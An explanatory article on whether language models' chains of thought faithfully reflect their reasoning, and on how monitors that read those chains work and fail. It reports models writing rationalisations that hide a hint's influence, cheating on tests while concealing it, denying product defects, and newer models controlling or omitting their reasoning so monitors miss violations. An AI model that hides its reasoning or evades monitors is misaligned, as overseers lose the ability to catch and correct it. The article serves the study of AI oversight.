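The wording of a question could also affect which facts a model recalls. A model might recall one release date for a film when asked whether it came out earlier than another film, and a different date when asked whether it came out later. The false date in the chain would then be what actually produced the answer. In the typical model with enough cases to analyse, about half of the unfaithful pairs had different facts but the same argument. The researchers suspect that the model selects its facts to fit a conclusion,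 since it gives the correct value in one version and a wrong one in the other. They also found that a simple classifier could partly predict a model's leaning from its internal activations before the chain began. Different recall can't explain another 18% of the pairs, in which the argument changed but the facts stayed the same.

This test can only detect a model that contradicts itself. A model with a hidden bias that affects both questions consistently would pass, and so might a model that has the answer from the start and writes reasoning that plays no part in producing it. Arcuschin and colleagues therefore describe consistent behaviour as necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient.

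They also searched for unjustified steps in correct answers to 215 problems from the Putnam, a very hard undergraduate mathematics competition. One problem asks for which whole numbers n the equation 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has a solution in positive whole numbers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with thinking off, tried one example for n = 2, which failed. It then claimed that "after careful examination of the constraints" it had found no solutions for any n of 2 or more. The conclusion was right, but the text contained no such examination.

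When the researchers showed Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 their own shortcuts in a new conversation, the models usually classified them as illogical. This makes it less likely that the models were unable to recognise the errors, though it doesn't prove that they recognised them while writing. All three reasoning models in the experiment took fewer of these shortcuts than comparable models from the same developers. The shortcuts are clearly invalid reasoning, but they are weaker evidence of unfaithfulness, because a model may really have reached its answer by trying one example and guessing. In that case, only its claim of a careful examination is false.

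### Looking inside the network

The most direct test compares the written reasoning with the computation inside the network. Researchers trace which internal features contributed to a particular word, then alter those features to see whether the output changes. Anthropic's 2025 circuit study (Lindsey et al.) made this comparison for Claude 3.5 Haiku's addition of 36 and 59, which the model explained only after answering.

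Another example from the study is stronger evidence, because the model wrote its steps before the answer. According to Barez and colleagues, the prompt contained a trigonometry problem and the hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote several steps ending in 4, one of which gave a cosine as 0.8. The researchers traced the source of the 0.8 and found that the model had worked backwards from the hint to a value that would lead to 4, though it presented this value as the result of a calculation. An editing test could easily have missed the problem, because the final answer may well have depended on the written 0.8.

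Such examples prove that a model can write an unfaithful chain, but they don't show how often this happens. Detailed tracing takes too much work to apply to thousands of long chains. Current methods also mostly analyse one token at a time, while a step of reasoning may span several sentences. Altering one feature can also disturb others. Methods that take less work, such as training a classifier to read facts from the activations, show that information is present but not that the model uses it.

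Barez and colleagues argue that some mismatch between a model's written reasoning and its computation is built in, because a network does many things in parallel while a chain of thought presents one sequence of steps. Given 24 ÷ 3, a network may recall the answer, recognise a line of the multiplication table and do the division at the same time. The evidence for this comes mainly from small models such as Llama-2 7B. Parallel computation makes omissions likely, but a chain can still be faithful, since by Barez and colleagues' definition it has to include only the important causes.

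### The argument from necessity

Many of these failures involve answers that a model could have given without a chain. It takes no working to copy an answer from a hint or to lean toward "no". The main argument for trusting chains of thought therefore concerns problems that are too hard to solve without them. It has three premises:

- The problem needs more steps in sequence than the model can carry out in one forward pass.
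- The model solves it too often for luck or memory to explain.
- In an ordinary language model, the results of those steps can reach later passes only through the written tokens.

The chain therefore carries intermediate results on which the answer depends. To conclude that it also informs a reader, we must also assume that its words mean the same to the reader as they do in the model's computation.

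Good evidence supports the first part of this argument. Large models did far worse on competition problems when He and colleagues replaced their chains with filler. Using filler matters because a model that does badly with no chain may only need more computation, which filler can provide. Lanham and colleagues found similar evidence, since their models depended most on the chain for algebra and long sums. Barez and colleagues, among the sharpest critics of trusting chains of thought, accept that a chain may be part of the necessary computation on hard tasks, and suggest judging faithfulness task by task.

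A model can depend on reasoning text that makes no sense to people, since small models trained on partly scrambled chains still made use of them. Bachmann and colleagues provide some evidence that this is unusual. They gave weaker models the beginning of a stronger model's chain, and as little as 20% of the chain greatly improved accuracy on problems the weaker models had been unable to solve. Qwen3-0.6B benefited even from the chains of GPT-OSS-20B, a different developer's model. An unrelated model could hardly have used those chains if they relied on a private code. However, both models learned from similar kinds of text, and people can't always understand text that a model can use.

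A more serious objection is that the influence a reader cares about may not need written steps. Suppose a manager asks a model to compare two suppliers, and the prompt mentions that one belongs to the manager's brother. Working out ten years of costs for each supplier may require a long chain, and every figure in it may be necessary and correct. But the model could choose assumptions that favour the brother's firm in a single pass, without mentioning him. The chain would then show how the model calculated the costs, but not why it chose those assumptions. In the trigonometry example, the model likewise needed no written steps to work backwards from the hint.

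It is also hard to know in advance which problems require a chain of thought. A task that looks laborious to a person may be one the model has memorised or can do in a single pass. The set of problems that require a chain also changes as models improve. If larger models can do longer sums without writing anything, the argument no longer applies to those sums, although it may apply to harder problems people then give them.

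### What outcome rewards do to the text

An outcome reward favours written steps only if they lead to more right answers. It does not encourage useful steps on problems that a model can learn to solve without them. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measured this effect on 40 kinds of puzzle and calculation by training small models with reinforcement learning and tracking two properties of their chains of thought.

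The first, causal importance, is the average change in the model's confidence in its final answer when the chain is cut short:

causal importance = (1/T) × [JS(p₁, p_T) + JS(p₂, p_T) + … + JS(p_T, p_T)]

Here T is the number of tokens in the chain, and pₖ is the probability of the model's final answer after the first k tokens. JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far apart two probabilities are and is zero when they are equal. Causal importance is zero if the final answer is as probable before the chain as after it.

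The researchers measured sufficiency by deleting the answer from the chain and having GPT-4o-mini predict it twice, once from the chain alone and once from the chain and the question. The chain counts as sufficient if the two predictions match. A chain that contains only a vague plan usually fails, because GPT-4o-mini needs the question to work out an answer.

In a model with 3 billion parameters, training raised accuracy, but causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and sufficiency fell on 17. Tasks that started with low values of either property rarely improved, and both properties rose reliably only where accuracy increased by more than 50 points. On geometry problems, the trained model wrote out slopes, equations and the final intersection. On a task that required rotating and cropping grids of numbers, it became more accurate while its chains shrank to general plans with no intermediate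 grids.

The measure of causal importance averages over the whole chain, so it depends on when the model reaches its answer. A model that works out its answer in the first tenth of the chain and spends the rest checking it scores about a ninth as high as one that finds its answer only in the last tenth. A low score could therefore mean either that the model ignored its chain or that it reached its answer early.

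Yu and colleagues avoided this problem in another experiment by training the same model to answer without a chain. On tasks where both properties had ended up low, the direct-answer model did about as well as the one that reasoned first, or slightly better, so the low-scoring chains were doing little for accuracy. On tasks where at least one property was high, reasoning first gave an 18-point advantage.

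In a more extreme case, one version of a model stopped writing any reasoning partway through training. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, trained Qwen3-8B to predict which of two research ideas would do better on a benchmark. The model gained 3 points for a right prediction and lost 3 for a wrong one. It also gained or lost half a point depending on whether it used the tags meant for its reasoning, and another half point depending on whether it labelled its answer. The version that stopped writing reasoning still earned the points for format. When the researchers penalised responses under 600 characters, it repeated three or four sentences before giving its prediction.

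Reasoning evidently wasn't needed for this task, since a version fine-tuned to give only the answer scored 77.1%, while most versions trained by reinforcement learning to reason first scored 71% to 73%. Versions that first learned from written examples of reasoning kept producing coherent text under one training method, but under another their text became shorter and more superficial. For example, the stated reason for preferring one idea was that it was "more recent", although the prompt gave no dates.

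Examples also helped in Yu and colleagues' experiments. They took eight tasks on which causal importance and sufficiency had both fallen close to zero and fine-tuned the model on chains written by OpenAI's o3-mini before reinforcement learning. With 64 examples, causal importance ended at about 0.4 and sufficiency at about 0.65, compared with 0.05 and less than 0.1 without examples. Even two or eight examples made some difference. Adding either property to the reward also worked, without lowering accuracy. The improvement remained when the researchers removed restatements of the question from the chains, to check that the model was not raising sufficiency just by copying the question.

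All of these models had 8 billion parameters or fewer, and they could learn to solve most of the puzzles without a chain. The results are therefore weak evidence about large models on hard problems, where written steps improve answers much more and training with an outcome reward is more likely to preserve them.

Neither of Yu and colleagues' measures would reveal an omitted hint, because a chain can determine the answer, and let a reader recover it, without mentioning what first led the model to that answer. Training can target such omissions, as in verbalization fine-tuning, a method Turpin and colleagues introduced in 2025. Arcuschin and colleagues report that it reduced undetected unfaithfulness from 88% to 6%.

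## Whether the reasoning will stay readable to those who monitor it

An overseer who wants to know whether a model is about to cause harm doesn't need a full account of how it reached its decision. If a programming agent can't fix a bug and its chain of thought mentions a plan to change the test that exposes it, the overseer knows enough to step in, even though the chain may leave out most of what led the model to cheat. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Monitorability*, define monitorability as the degree to which an observer can identify particular aspects of a model's actions, such as whether they will cause harm. They argue that most practical purposes don't require faithfulness. A chain that omits the influence of a planted hint is unfaithful, but the omission matters to the overseer only if they are looking for that kind of influence.

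A chain could give the model's reasons faithfully and still be useless to an overseer, for instance if it were written in a shorthand that nobody else could read. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, therefore have a language model rate each chain on legibility (whether a person can follow it) and coverage (whether it contains the reasoning behind the output).

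OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a more direct measure of monitorability. One model does a task, and a second model, the monitor, answers a question about what the first one did, such as whether a change to the prompt influenced its answer, which steps it took, or whether its code cheats on the tests. The score is the product of two rates, so a monitor that catches 80% of the cases it should flag and clears 90% of the others scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores 0. In these tests, longer chains are generally easier to monitor, and monitors that can read the chain do much better than those that see only the model's actions.

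### A useful but fragile safeguard

In July 2025, 41 researchers published a joint position on monitoring chains of thought, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025). They included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), but wrote as individuals. They recommend monitoring as one layer of safety among several, and warn that developers could easily lose the ability to do so.

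Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why monitoring a model's chain of thought works. On hard tasks, the model needs the chain to store intermediate results. On easier tasks, models often write out their reasoning anyway. For example, some models have written "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in a test. Korbak and colleagues admit that nobody knows how much of monitoring's success so far depends on this need and how much on habit. The distinction matters because a model could lose the habit even if its tasks stayed the same.

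They also describe four ways monitorability could decline. As developers scale up reinforcement learning with outcome rewards, the text may drift away from ordinary language because human data has less influence on it. Rewarding the chain itself, for example for being short or inoffensive, may weaken its connection to what the model does. Training the answers to please people may also change how the chain reads, since the same weights usually produce both. Finally, latent reasoning models might not need words at all.

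Korbak and colleagues want developers to measure monitorability, publish the results, and consider them when deciding whether to train or release a model. For example, a developer might go back to an earlier version if monitorability fell during training. But they think a developer could reasonably accept a small loss of monitorability if supervising the reasoning made the model much safer. Under the European Union's code of practice, developers now file such reports with the EU's AI Office, according to The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026).

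### How well models control their chains

Monitoring would be less trustworthy if models could change the form or content of their chains at will, an ability called controllability. In March 2026, OpenAI and researchers from several universities published a test of this ability in *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*. The test has more than 13,000 tasks, each pairing a benchmark problem with an instruction about the chain, such as to use only lowercase letters or avoid a certain word. The score is the share of chains that follow the instruction.

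The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports that most of the 13 models scored below 10% on following such instructions in their reasoning, although they followed them far more often in their final answers. Many noticed in their chains that they were breaking the instruction and then continued to break it.

The highest reported score differs between sources. OpenAI says that no current frontier model exceeded 15.4%, while The Decoder gives 36.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Shivam's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests* also gives 15.4% as the top score, although it lists Claude 3.7 Sonnet among the 13 models. Both figures could be right if OpenAI no longer counted that model as current, but this is a guess.

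Larger models were somewhat better at controlling their chains of thought, and telling models that someone was monitoring them raised scores slightly. Longer reasoning lowered scores, as did reinforcement learning, which cut the score of a 7-billion-parameter model by more than a factor of ten. OpenAI concluded that controllability was unlikely to be a major risk to monitoring at the time, but it didn't know why scores were low or whether they would stay low. It also noted that following a harmless style instruction is only a stand-in for what a misaligned model might do.

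### GPT-6 Astra

Scores rose sharply within six months. Among chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 Thinking followed the instruction in 1.7% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and GPT-6 Astra in 60.9%. The length limit matters because longer chains are harder to control, but it also means these figures aren't directly comparable with the March scores. The increase appeared in all three sets of questions and all eight kinds of instruction.

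In one example, the models had to alternate uppercase and lowercase letters while solving a physics problem. GPT-5.5 spent much of its chain discussing whether to comply, and GPT-5.6 Sol resorted to symbols. Astra wrote out the whole calculation in the required style. All three got the right answer.

Astra was also harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol when nobody gave it a reason to hide anything. Most of the difference came from its shorter chains, which often left out the evidence the monitor needed and were sometimes empty. The gap mostly closed for longer chains, though it remained in two tests, where a change in the prompt shifted Astra's answers but the reasons in its chain looked independent of the change. A monitor that saw only the actions did better on Astra than on Sol, although some of that improvement came from quirks of the tests. A monitor that saw both the chain and the actions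 still generally did worse on Astra.

Astra can also do much more without writing any steps. OpenAI cites tests by AISI which suggest that the length of task it can complete this way, measured by how long a human would take, may have grown about tenfold. OpenAI has no plans to offer a setting that turns Astra's reasoning off, but this ability makes written steps less necessary even when reasoning is on.

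OpenAI released Astra anyway, mainly because the model behaved better in its other tests. When OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal programming tasks, its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's responses and 73 of Sol's. The drop is encouraging, but part of it could come from misbehaviour that was harder for the monitor to spot. OpenAI says it will not accept a further loss of monitoring "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that a model is aligned. Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks* points out that OpenAI did not define the limit.

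Later reports show no recovery. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's statement that Astra's successor is better than Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* stated in December 2026, based on AISI's pre-release testing of models, that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

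Reading the chain of thought doesn't always help a monitor. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes an AISI simulation in which GPT-6.2 Astra reviewed records of violations by GPT-6 Astra. The monitor missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full chain of thought. A plausible explanation in the chain may have reassured the monitor, and AISI warns that models from the same family may share blind spots. OpenAI didn't publish the number of records or explain the result, so it shouldn't outweigh the broader finding that chains usually help.

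### What makes models harder to monitor

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) measures two proxies for monitorability: how capable a model is without written steps, and how controllable its chain of thought is. Better pretraining and some changes in architecture raise capability without written steps, while reinforcement learning and training on text written by models can raise controllability. OpenAI concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent.

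The study measures pretraining by perplexity, which shows how well a base model predicts text. For a text of N tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × sum of log P(each token | the tokens before it))

Lower perplexity means better prediction. A model that gives every token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, and one that gives every token one half has a perplexity of 2. Lower perplexity could plausibly go with more unwritten reasoning, because text often states a conclusion without the steps that lead to it, and a model can predict such a conclusion well only by working it out internally. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence that perplexity and unwritten reasoning are strongly correlated across models. If so, the conflict with monitoring is hard to avoid, since pretraining aims to lower perplexity.

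The role of architecture is more disputed. draganover cites a press report that Astra is a looped transformer, which repeats its layers to do more serial work. According to Gizmodo, Tomek Korbak, then at OpenAI, attributed Astra's lower monitorability to greater intelligence rather than to its architecture. The November study, which he co-wrote, finds that some architectural changes improve reasoning without written steps. Both can be true if Astra's own changes contributed little, but the study makes it harder to dismiss architecture in general.

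The result on reinforcement learning seems to contradict the March study, in which such training lowered controllability. OpenAI had already seen controllability rise during reinforcement learning in Astra, unlike in earlier models. Differences in what the models learned probably explain much of the disagreement. The model in the March test, OLMo-3-7B-RL-Zero-Math, was small and practised mathematics. Rewarding right answers in mathematics does not train a model to follow instructions about style, and may even erode that skill. After similar training, R1-Zero followed explicit instructions less well than its base model. Training for a commercial model covers far more kinds of task, presumably including many that reward following instructions exactly. That skill may carry over to the chain of thought even if no grader reads it.

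Length could account for another part of the March result, because slips add up over a long chain, as reasoning errors do. A model with a 0.1% chance of breaking an instruction at each token would follow it throughout 37% of chains of 1,000 tokens but only 0.7% of chains of 5,000. Reinforcement learning on mathematics often makes chains several times longer, so the score could fall steeply even if the model were no worse at controlling each token. Comparing chains of equal length before and after training would show how much of the drop length explains. Length can't explain Astra's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol, which held at equal lengths.

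Astra's growing ability to work without written steps may also have contributed, since OpenAI found that this ability rose together with controllability. A model that can do a calculation internally is freer to write its chain in whatever form the user asks for, because the chain doesn't have to contain the words the calculation requires.

Neither proxy directly measures danger. Inc. Russia reports that in some tests, models with more control over their chains were no better at getting past a monitor. It also describes an earlier OpenAI finding that a smaller model with a long chain can sometimes match a larger model with a short one and is easier to monitor, but takes more computation. Developers could therefore regain some monitorability by accepting the slower, more expensive responses they are otherwise trying to avoid.

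### Keeping graders from seeing the chain

OpenAI's main precaution is to avoid grading chains of thought during reinforcement learning. If a grader penalised any mention of cheating in the chain, a model could earn a higher reward either by not cheating or by not mentioning it. A grader that sees only the answer doesn't directly reward leaving cheating out of the chain. Not every developer takes this precaution; DeepSeek graded R1's chains for language and safety.

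The practice can also fail by accident. In 2026, OpenAI disclosed that graders had seen the chains of thought in some training runs for several models, including GPT-5.4 Instant and GPT-5.4 mini. It found no clear reduction in monitorability but couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure, and it kept its policy. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* judged that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the concern the news would otherwise have added about deploying those models.

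A chain of thought can become harder to monitor even when it is hidden from graders. OpenAI is fairly confident that Astra's training involved no significant direct grading of the chain, yet Astra's monitorability fell. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) identifies a cause other than direct grading, which is rewards that fail to capture what the developers want. A badly designed reward for the answer can therefore damage the chain too.

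### Training chains to be informative

Some researchers propose training models to be monitorable instead of only protecting what monitorability they have. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, reward a chain for how much it reveals about the output beyond what the prompt already reveals. The model writes n chains and outputs for the same prompt. For output oᵢ, which followed chain zᵢ, the reward is

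(1 / length of oᵢ) × [log P(oᵢ | prompt, zᵢ) − log(average of P(oᵢ | prompt, zₖ) over all n chains)]

Suppose an output of one token has a probability of 0.8 after its own chain, and of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2 after three others. The average is 0.3, so the reward is log(0.8 / 0.3), or about 0.98. If the output were equally likely after all four chains, the reward would be zero, because an observer would learn nothing about the output from the chain. The reward is also zero whenever the model is certain to give the same output, however clear its chain is.

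The method also caps the reward for the most informative quarter of chains, so that training concentrates on the rest. It penalises changes in which outputs follow from a given chain, which discourages the model from giving ordinary words a private meaning. No monitor takes part in training, so the model has no particular monitor to learn to deceive.

Anwar and colleagues first shortened GPT-OSS-120B's chains with a length penalty. On graduate-level science questions, this lowered a combined rating of legibility and coverage from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. Their new training method recovered 56% of that loss while keeping 80% of the reduction in tokens. It recovered 42% of the loss on MMLU-Pro and 24% on the AIME. The abstract says the method recovers "most or all" of the lost monitorability, which overstates these results.

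A second experiment used a 7-billion-parameter model that had learned in earlier training to pass visible programming tests with code that failed hidden ones. Its chains of thought gave no sign of this.

| | Before | Reward for information only | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses that cheat | 86.3 | 10.7 | 26.6 |
| Responses that pass the hidden tests | 11.2 | 20.7 | 48.6 |
| Cheating that the monitor catches | 1.4 | 54.5 | 37.4 |
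| Other responses wrongly flagged | 2.9 | 20.1 | 3.9 |

*Per cent.*

With the full method, the share of all responses that cheated without being caught fell from about 85% to about 17%. Most of the drop came from less cheating rather than more revealing chains of thought, and the monitor still missed nearly two thirds of the remaining cheating. In a third experiment, on a model that had learned to deny product defects to customers, denials fell from 56% to 25% of the relevant cases, and the share of denials that the monitor caught rose from 40% to 93%.

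The method also helped a model that nobody had deliberately damaged. On three safety benchmarks, two monitors became 3 to 11 percentage points more accurate at predicting from part of a chain whether the response would be unsafe. A classifier that read the model's activations also improved. There is weaker evidence that the chains came to influence the answer more. In most comparisons, the share of chains with at least one passage that clearly changed the likely answer rose by only a few percentage points, with wide margins of error.

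*Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) instead rewards the model when a monitor reads its chain of thought and judges its behaviour correctly. The model gets 4 points when the monitor correctly detects the behaviour it is looking for, loses 2 when the monitor is wrong, and gets none when the monitor correctly finds no such behaviour. This directly trains the model to be easier to monitor, but it could encourage the model to misbehave openly, since that scores higher than behaving well. The paper acknowledges that the reward does not guarantee that the model stays accurate at its tasks.

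Both methods put pressure on the chain, which developers try to avoid when they hide it from graders. Anwar and colleagues reduce the risk by leaving out the monitor, and on science questions they found no meaningful increase in controllability after accounting for length. But they tested models in which researchers had deliberately created failures, and they leave open whether the gains would survive further training or extend to failures that arise naturally in stronger agents. The method can also make reasoning longer, so that it takes more compute. When training started from the uncompressed GPT-OSS-120B, the version with the looser limit on change wrote chains of 115 sentences on average, up from 71.
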